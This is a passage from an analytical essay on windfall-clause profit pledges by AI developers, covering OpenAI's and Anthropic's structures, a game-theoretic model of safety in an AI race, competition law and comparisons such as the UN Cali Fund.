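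Investors had made some of their money conditional on the change. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised that year would turn into debt if the company didn't restructure within two years. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* describes the next deal as a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank, half of which depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* instead reports that SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion. By either account, keeping the cap would have put at least $10 billion at risk.

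This is strong evidence that investors price in such commitments and will bargain to remove them, but it is weaker evidence about a windfall clause, because a cap can take far more of an investor's return. Suppose an investor has a 2% chance of a 500-fold return and otherwise gets nothing. Each dollar invested has an expected return of $10 without any commitment, $9 under a clause that takes 10% of a windfall, and $2 under a 100-fold cap.

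OpenAI's history also shows that a firm with such a commitment need not fall behind. It released ChatGPT in 2022 and led the industry while the cap was in force, and Microsoft committed about $13 billion to it on those terms. The cap became a problem when OpenAI needed tens of billions more and investors could put their money into several comparable developers.

Competition wasn't the only cause of the change. SoftBank would have earned more without the cap even if OpenAI had no rivals, so the rivals mainly gave SoftBank bargaining power. A conventional structure also makes it easier to list on a stock exchange and to pay employees in shares. *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), a column published by Advisor Perspectives, described the change as a further departure from OpenAI's nonprofit mission that gave the company more reason to maximize profit.

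Regulators and Microsoft also shaped the outcome. OpenAI had proposed in 2024 to become a conventional company, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and the compromise left the nonprofit in charge. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes the final deal as the result of months of bitter negotiations with parties that could have blocked it. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares.

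Investors therefore accepted a very large charitable shareholder but not a limit on their own returns. This suggests that they objected partly to the form of the commitment, which made their stakes hard to value. A windfall clause that grants ordinary shares might meet less resistance than a cap. No outside creditor had to consent to the change, because OpenAI's own nonprofit controlled the company and was entitled to the excess profits. An independent recipient could have held out for a better price or refused.

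### Anthropic's structure and share offering

Anthropic limits its investors' control but has never capped their returns. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. The trust's shares have no claim on profits, so the trust reduces investors' influence without directly reducing their returns. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

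Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund a month before its IPO. The plan still needed stockholder approval, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Counting the fund, the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' gifts, Anthropic expects to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). About half of its employees take part in the matching program.

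Other shareholders bear only part of that 20%. The founders' pledges, about 7.5% of the company, come out of their own shares. The fund accounts for another 5%. The remaining 7.5% or so consists of shares that employees give and shares that the company adds, and only those the company adds dilute other shareholders.

The promises didn't stop Anthropic from raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The 5% fund alone could cost shareholders more than the 4% in the earlier estimate, and they would bear that cost whether or not a windfall arrived.

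The fund could also end up taking more than a windfall clause would. Its stake may rise by two percentage points each time the company's value grows by half. If the company grows from a baseline of $1.5 trillion to the $43 trillion in the earlier example, its value will have grown by half eight times. The fund would then hold 21% of the company, while a clause would take about 10% of its profit.

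Investors may have given these promises little weight because Anthropic and its founders can reverse them. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the promises. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The offering shows that investors will buy into a company that says it will give a lot away, but not whether they would accept a contract that forced it to.

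### Signing early and signing late

The pledge costs shareholders more as a windfall looks more likely. In the example of a firm that might earn 2% of gross world product in ten years, the pledge costs them about $1.7 billion if the chance is 0.1%, $17 billion if it is 1% and $335 billion if it is 20%. O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of $649 million dates from 2020, when a windfall seemed decades away.

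A board that waits therefore has a growing reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the firms most willing to sign should be those with the least chance of a windfall. They present this as reassurance, since signing won't make a firm look like a future giant. But it also means that the easiest pledges to obtain are the least likely to pay out, and that investors might conclude from a signature that managers doubt the firm's prospects.

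A firm that signs early gains goodwill immediately, while the payments come later, if at all. This partly offsets the disadvantage, and the firm can come out ahead even if the goodwill is worth only as much as the payments. The public can also gain early if people worry less about AI because they know they will share in its profits. Both effects depend on people believing a promise of payments that are distant and unlikely.

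To attract latecomers, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest lower rates for firms that have a better chance of a windfall when they sign, which would keep the expected cost similar for everyone. But a firm that knew it could get a lower rate by waiting would have less reason to sign now, so the discount would have to be smaller than the benefit of signing early.

Bova and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which models a race where developers can gain speed by neglecting safety. They compare early clauses, which firms join before learning how capable their rivals are, with late clauses, which firms join afterward. When everyone's capabilities are public, it is often rational to join a wider range of late clauses than early ones. They conclude that early pledges are credible, because firms wouldn't want to back out after learning more about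 the competition.

The model doesn't remove the timing problem. Its firms consider how the clause changes the race, including the danger of an unsafe one, whereas the $335 billion above includes only shareholders' financial losses. A leading developer might sign late for the reason the model gives if it feared a reckless race, but it would not if it thought it would win safely or if its shareholders cared only about returns.

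### Whether a pledge could speed up the race

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post by the forum writer Larks, argues that a pledge could make winning more valuable to the people who run AI companies, even if it makes winning less valuable to investors. A chief executive normally has personal control over very little of a company's profit. If the clause lets managers choose which causes receive the windfall, it gives them control of money that would otherwise go to a broad group of investors.

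If a founder owns 10% of a firm that earns $2.2 trillion before tax, or 2% of GWP, the founder's share of the profit is $220 billion without a pledge. With a pledge, the firm gives away $230 billion and the founder's share of the rest is $197 billion. But if the founder also directs the gifts, the total under the founder's influence is $427 billion, nearly twice as much as without a pledge. The founder can't spend the gifts on personal luxuries, but Larks thinks many very rich people care more about political and charitable causes.

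A badly designed clause would give rivals more to fear from losing. In an ordinary race, the head of a losing company probably owns some of the winner's shares through a pension or an index fund, which makes losing less painful. Under such a clause, he would get less from those shares and watch a competitor spend hundreds of billions on causes he might detest. Larks expects the clause to encourage a destructive race, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues hoped it would reassure the public and make the arrival of advanced AI less turbulent.

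One commenter replied that the distribution systems sketched in the 2020 report use bodies that the developer doesn't control. Larks answered that no company known to have made such a promise had set up a binding trust, and that if one did, its managers would have great influence over the trust's design. Another reader asked whether board oversight would help. Larks thought it would stop only gross abuses, because many technology founders have special voting shares or boards full of friends.

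A third suggestion was to let shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. This would stop a chief executive from gaining control over it, but shareholders who already give to charity could reduce their other gifts, so the clause would change almost nothing for them.

The objection is strong against a fund that the company or its founders control, but much weaker against a clause with an independent recipient. Anthropic's fund, which the company owns, is closer to what Larks feared than to what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Personal pledges that let founders choose the charities are also closer to what Larks feared, although they don't take money from other investors.

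The original proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests persuading firms to sign by giving them some influence over how the recipient spends the windfall. More influence makes the pledge more attractive to a firm's managers but also more alarming to its competitors.

Larks's preferred remedy is to fix the beneficiaries in advance. If every developer promised its windfall to the same beneficiaries, for example as equal cash payments to everyone, the head of a losing company would know that the money would go to them whoever won. One firm can't achieve this by signing on its own, because its rivals could still choose other beneficiaries or promise nothing.

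## Conditional pledges, competition law and firms that stay out

If a developer signs a windfall clause before its rivals do, it bears the cost alone. A conditional pledge avoids this because it takes effect only if named rivals also sign. Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

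Suppose three developers are each worth $1.5 trillion, and an unconditional pledge would cut a signatory's value by 4%. A developer that signs alone costs its shareholders $60 billion. If each pledge takes effect only once all three have signed, a developer that signs first loses nothing until the others join. Its board therefore only has to compare everyone being bound with no one being bound. It also can't leave the giving to its rivals, because their pledges won't take effect if it refuses to sign.

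For the same reason, every firm has a veto. A developer that expects to win the race can block the pledge by not signing, or demand a lower rate in exchange for signing. If each of five firms has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five sign is only 59%. If the pledge needs only four of the five, the chance of getting enough signatures rises to 92%, but then each firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign.

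The pledge should name the firms whose signatures count and become permanent once they have all signed. If it required every competitor at the time of the windfall to have signed, a startup founded the year before could release everyone from the pledge by refusing to sign. A signatory's allies might set up a startup for that purpose.

### How a shared pledge could make the race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack used a conditional pledge of this kind in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The pledge takes effect only if all competitors join, and they added it to an earlier model of a race to build AI that transforms society. Each firm has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its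 score is *c* − *s*. The firm with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

Firms may also mind losing less than they would in a pure winner-take-all contest. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 0, the firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The winner's payoff is *s*, the winner's safety, and a loser's is (1 − *e*) × *s*.

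Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2. The rival gains by doing so if *s* − 0.2 is more than 0.5 × *s*, or whenever *s* is above 0.4. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

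A windfall clause adds the share of the prize that the winner gives away, τ, and "donation enmity", *d*, which measures how bad the donations are compared with a disaster. The payoffs become:

- winner: (1 − τ*d*) × *s*
- loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)] × *s*

Winners and losers value the donated part equally, so a larger pledge leaves less to fight over. The firms behave as if enmity had fallen to

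*e*′ = *e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*).

Averaged over all possible capabilities, with two firms and μ at least as large as *e*, the paper's equations simplify to:

- expected safety without a clause: *S* = 1 − *e*/μ + *e*²/(3μ²)
- expected payoff without a clause: *S* × (1 − *e*/2)

With a clause, *e*′ replaces *e* in both formulas, and the payoff is also multiplied by (1 − τ*d*). The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. The 10% and 50% rows are calculated from the paper's equations, and the paper does not report them.

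| Share pledged | Donation enmity | Expected safety | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.771 | 0.578 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.784 | 0.576 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.852 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.788 | 0.595 |

Pledging everything removes the risk of disaster and leaves both firms better off. A 10% pledge barely changes the race, and that is what the illustrative windfall function takes from a firm earning about 1.9% of GWP. With a donation enmity of 0.4, the firms would prefer no clause to any pledge below about 64%, and the windfall function always takes less than half. They would accept a 10% pledge if they liked the causes better, but it would still do little for safety. Even if they valued the donations as much as their own profits, expected safety would reach only 0.792.

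More competitors make the race more dangerous and the pledge more attractive. With five firms, expected safety without a clause falls to 0.548 and the expected payoff to 0.329. Each firm would then gain from a full pledge if its donation enmity was below 0.671, so it might sign even if it would rather a rival kept the money than gave it to these causes. A 10% pledge with a donation enmity of 0.4 would now make the firms slightly better off, but would raise expected safety only to 0.568.

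Firms that already know their capabilities can choose a pledge just large enough for full safety. In the example of a leader ahead by 0.2, with a donation enmity of 0.4, that pledge is about 71%. It raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.714, because removing a 60% chance of disaster outweighs what the leader loses by donating.

### Where the model is too generous

The model assumes that the winner pays. Bova, Müller and Harack argue that firms have a strong incentive to find ways to commit credibly, because they all gain from a safer race. But once a firm has won safely, it already has that benefit, and paying only costs it money. Their finding that early pledges are credible concerns whether firms would want to leave during the race, not whether the winner would pay afterward. If everyone expects a winner to honor a full pledge only half the time, the effect is the same as a 50% pledge,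 and expected safety falls from 1 to 0.852. The quality of the contract and the courts therefore affects safety as well as the amount paid.

The model also has no capital market. It counts a firm's money as part of its capability and assumes that signing the pledge leaves that capability unchanged. But investors would hardly fund a company that had promised away its entire windfall. A joint pledge stops them from switching to a rival developer, but they could still invest in another industry. If a 10% pledge reduced the maximum capability by 6%, expected safety would fall back to 0.771, its level before the pledge.

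The assumption that winners and losers value the donations equally matters even more. Larks objected that a chief executive might direct the windfall to causes that rivals dislike. Suppose the winner values the donations as much as profit, while the loser dislikes them as much as it would dislike the rival's profits. The payoffs are then the same as without a clause, so even a full pledge does not make the race safer. If the loser dislikes the donations more than the profits, the pledge makes the race more dangerous. The safety argument therefore depends on an independent recipient whose causes all the firms can accept.

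### Whether rivals may agree to sign

A conditional pledge is explicitly a joint decision by competitors, which makes it suspect under competition law. European Union law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and can apply to any foreign company that does business there. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, find no immediate problem with an ordinary windfall clause, because the developer contracts with a recipient that isn't a competitor. A problem would arise if rivals assured one another that they would all sign, which would be an "agreement to agree". An informal understanding is enough, and the breach would happen when they reached it, even if no windfall followed.

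Hua and Belfield still consider the risk low. A regulator can show that a price-fixing agreement is unlawful without proving its effects, but here it would probably have to show that joint signing was likely to reduce output or innovation. It could argue that firms would hold back sales to avoid the clause. The bracket schedule weakens that argument, since a signatory keeps at least half of each additional dollar of profit. The regulator would also need strong evidence. In *European Night Services* (1998), an EU court rejected the European Commission's case against a joint venture for overnight trains because the case rested on an unsupported hypothesis.

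The safety argument for a joint pledge gives a competition regulator stronger grounds to challenge it. In the Bova model, firms become safer because they compete less hard and develop AI more slowly. A company that used the model to persuade its rivals to sign would create evidence that the pledge was meant to reduce competition. A 10% pledge is easier to defend than a full one because it has little effect on competition or the speed of development.

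Bridge also thinks a breach is unlikely under British law, but he worries more about publicity. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that developers who loudly announce their signatures and urge others to follow might be engaging in a "concerted practice", a form of coordination that needs no agreement. Bridge relies on a 2016 case about shipping lines that had publicly announced planned price increases. The European Commission closed that case without deciding whether the companies had broken the law, after they promised to change their announcements. It is therefore weaker support than Bridge suggests when he describes it as a finding that they broke the law.

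If a British regulator did find a breach, English courts would treat the pledges as void, and each firm could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Bridge points out that a developer with a windfall might welcome this. Suppose it makes a profit of $2.2 trillion on revenue of $5.5 trillion and owes $230 billion a year under the pledge. The maximum fine would be $550 billion, less than two and a half years of payments, and the firm would then be free of the pledge. A government that wanted to tax the windfall itself might also welcome that outcome.

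Both EU and British law exempt agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave enough competition. Bridge thinks the progress condition is the difficult one, and suggests making economic growth a stated purpose of both the pledge and the recipient. The consumer condition looks at least as hard to meet, because it normally concerns the people who buy the product, whereas a windfall clause would send much of its money to people who may never have paid for an AI service.

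### The American position

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others under the "rule of reason". A joint promise to give away profits would probably fall under the rule of reason. A version in which the winner compensated the losing firms' shareholders would appeal more to boards, but it would look much more like a cartel.

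Good intentions are a limited defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public. An appeals court was more receptive in a later case about charity, *United States v. Brown University* (1993). MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them, and the court held that the trial judge should have given more weight to the social benefits, such as access for poorer students.

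Signing through an intermediary wouldn't necessarily protect developers from a conspiracy claim. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors to demand minimum ticket prices, and each could see that the others had received the same letter. The Supreme Court allowed an inference that the distributors had conspired, without proof that they had spoken to one another. A recipient that told five developers that each pledge depended on the other four would create similar evidence.

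A current lawsuit shows how plaintiffs can use companies' public statements against them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued in September over an alleged pact to slow development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and the heads of the other companies had responded favorably the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

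A windfall pledge is easier to defend under competition law than a coordinated slowdown, because it doesn't directly reduce what customers get. But developers can't count on a special exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that large AI developers asked Congress and regulators for broad protection for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the developers wanted to keep out competitors.

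An exemption may not be necessary. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law is enough. Official guidance is limited for now. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC's list of topics includes "conditional dealing with competitors", which might cover a pledge that depends on rivals signing.

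### Publicity that earns goodwill without inviting rivals

A developer that followed Bridge's advice not to publicize signing would lose much of the goodwill that is its main commercial reason to sign. Hua and Belfield instead recommend publicizing it. They think favorable publicity could make investors see a payment as a success, which would reduce the firm's incentive to avoid triggering the clause and so reduce the legal risk too.

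The two recommendations are easier to reconcile when a pledge is unconditional. A developer can announce that it has signed, publish the terms and explain what it expects to gain, without mentioning its competitors or its future prices and products. Saying "we will sign if they do" is much riskier, but a conditional pledge contains that offer. Hua and Belfield's preferred safeguard is to drop the agreement between rivals. Developers that want the condition should therefore ask the competition authorities about a draft before discussing it with each other.

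### If American firms sign and others don't

If the leading American developers make their pledges conditional on signatures from DeepSeek and Alibaba, either Chinese company can keep the pledge from binding anyone by refusing to sign. Even if both sign, a recipient could have difficulty enforcing the pledge against them in China. The condition should therefore require more than a signature, such as money or shares deposited in a third country.

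If the American developers leave Chinese firms out of the condition, they bear a fundraising cost that their foreign rivals avoid. The pledge would still be worth having as a way to share wealth if there were, say, an 80% chance that the firms earning a windfall would be signatories.

A pledge that binds only one firm would do less for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* leaves competitors other than firms, and pledges across borders, to future research, but the same payoffs can be applied to a one-firm pledge. One example is the same two firms, 0.2 apart, with a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.4.

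| Who is bound | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.4 |
| Only the leader | 0.5 |
| Only the firm behind | 1 |
| Both firms | 1 |

If only the leading firm has signed, its rival would still keep the whole prize by overtaking, so the leader can't be much more careful without risking its lead. The leader can be careful if only the firm behind has signed, because that firm would gain little from overtaking. A pledge that binds only American firms therefore improves safety least while those firms are ahead.

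Open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to run, may never earn a windfall, because the profits go to cloud companies that host the models or businesses that use them. A pledge signed only by model developers would not cover those profits. Free models could also push prices down so far that no developer earns 1% of GWP. The clause would then pay nothing, though customers would already have received much of the benefit.

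### The Cali Fund

A United Nations fund for nature shows what can happen when firms are asked to share profits and their rivals don't have to. Governments created the Cali Fund at a biodiversity conference in Colombia in 2024. It asks companies that profit from digital genetic data from plants, animals and microbes to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of revenue. Drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies use this data, which is free to access. Half the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

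The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix had paid $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other firms had promised a total of $3,571. A drug company with $20 billion of profit would owe $200 million at the 1% rate.

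Payment is voluntary, and Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. An adviser at another organization knew of no country that had, or was discussing, a law to encourage payment. A conditional pledge is designed to address Landry's point, but companies have other objections. They want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, and assurance that a country won't charge them again for the same genetic data. The drug industry's international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

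Governments took up the problem at their next conference, in Armenia in October 2026. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates as "indicative" and proposed annual certificates for companies that pay. It left the certificates' legal effect to further work and would set up a new working group to report to the following conference, due in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The draft would also allow early spending once the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

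The comparison is inexact because the Cali Fund seeks money now and has no contract to enforce, while a windfall clause is a binding promise that may never cost a company anything. Landry also cautions that the small sum doesn't by itself prove the fund a failure. Still, the fund's 1% rate matches the windfall function's rate in the band that the largest technology companies have already entered. Governments agreed on a fair percentage, but that was not enough to make companies pay it.

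### Rules that could reach outsiders

A government could buy AI services only from developers that had signed the pledge. This would work best while a windfall looked unlikely. A contract that brought in $3 billion of profit a year for ten years would be worth about $18 billion today at a 10% discount rate. That would just cover the pledge's expected cost of $17 billion for a firm with a 1% chance of earning 2% of GWP in ten years. At a 20% chance, the expected cost would be $335 billion, far more than the contract would be worth. Procurement law can also limit such conditions. EU rules, for example, require conditions to relate to what the public body is buying, and don't let it demand a general policy of social responsibility from bidders.

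Outsiders would have a stronger reason to sign a pledge if they couldn't sell in a country without it. If the European Union required one from every large AI company, a Chinese or American developer would have to sign or give up the whole European market. American developers could lobby for such a law together, because the US Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't stop competitors from jointly seeking legislation. A legal requirement would also remove the need for an agreement between the developers.

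But a compulsory pledge is close to a tax, and the government imposing it would be tempted to keep the money. Other governments might retaliate, as the United States has threatened to do over digital services taxes. The threat of exclusion is also weaker against a developer that has already lost part of the market, as DeepSeek did when Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices in early 2025.

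Export licenses offer another way to reach foreign developers that need American chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. The government could in theory require the buyers to sign a windfall clause instead, though China would probably resist and has been building up its own chip industry. Signatories shouldn't try to pressure outsiders into signing by jointly refusing to deal with them, since American courts can treat a boycott by competitors as harshly as price-fixing.

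For open-weight models, a developer could put the obligation in the model's license. Meta's license for its Llama models requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model was released to ask for separate permission. A developer could let everyone use its model for free but require any company whose profits exceed 1% of gross world product to have signed a windfall clause. This would cover firms that profit from a model they didn't build. But it depends on the developer wanting such a term, and DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone use, modify and sell it without paying.
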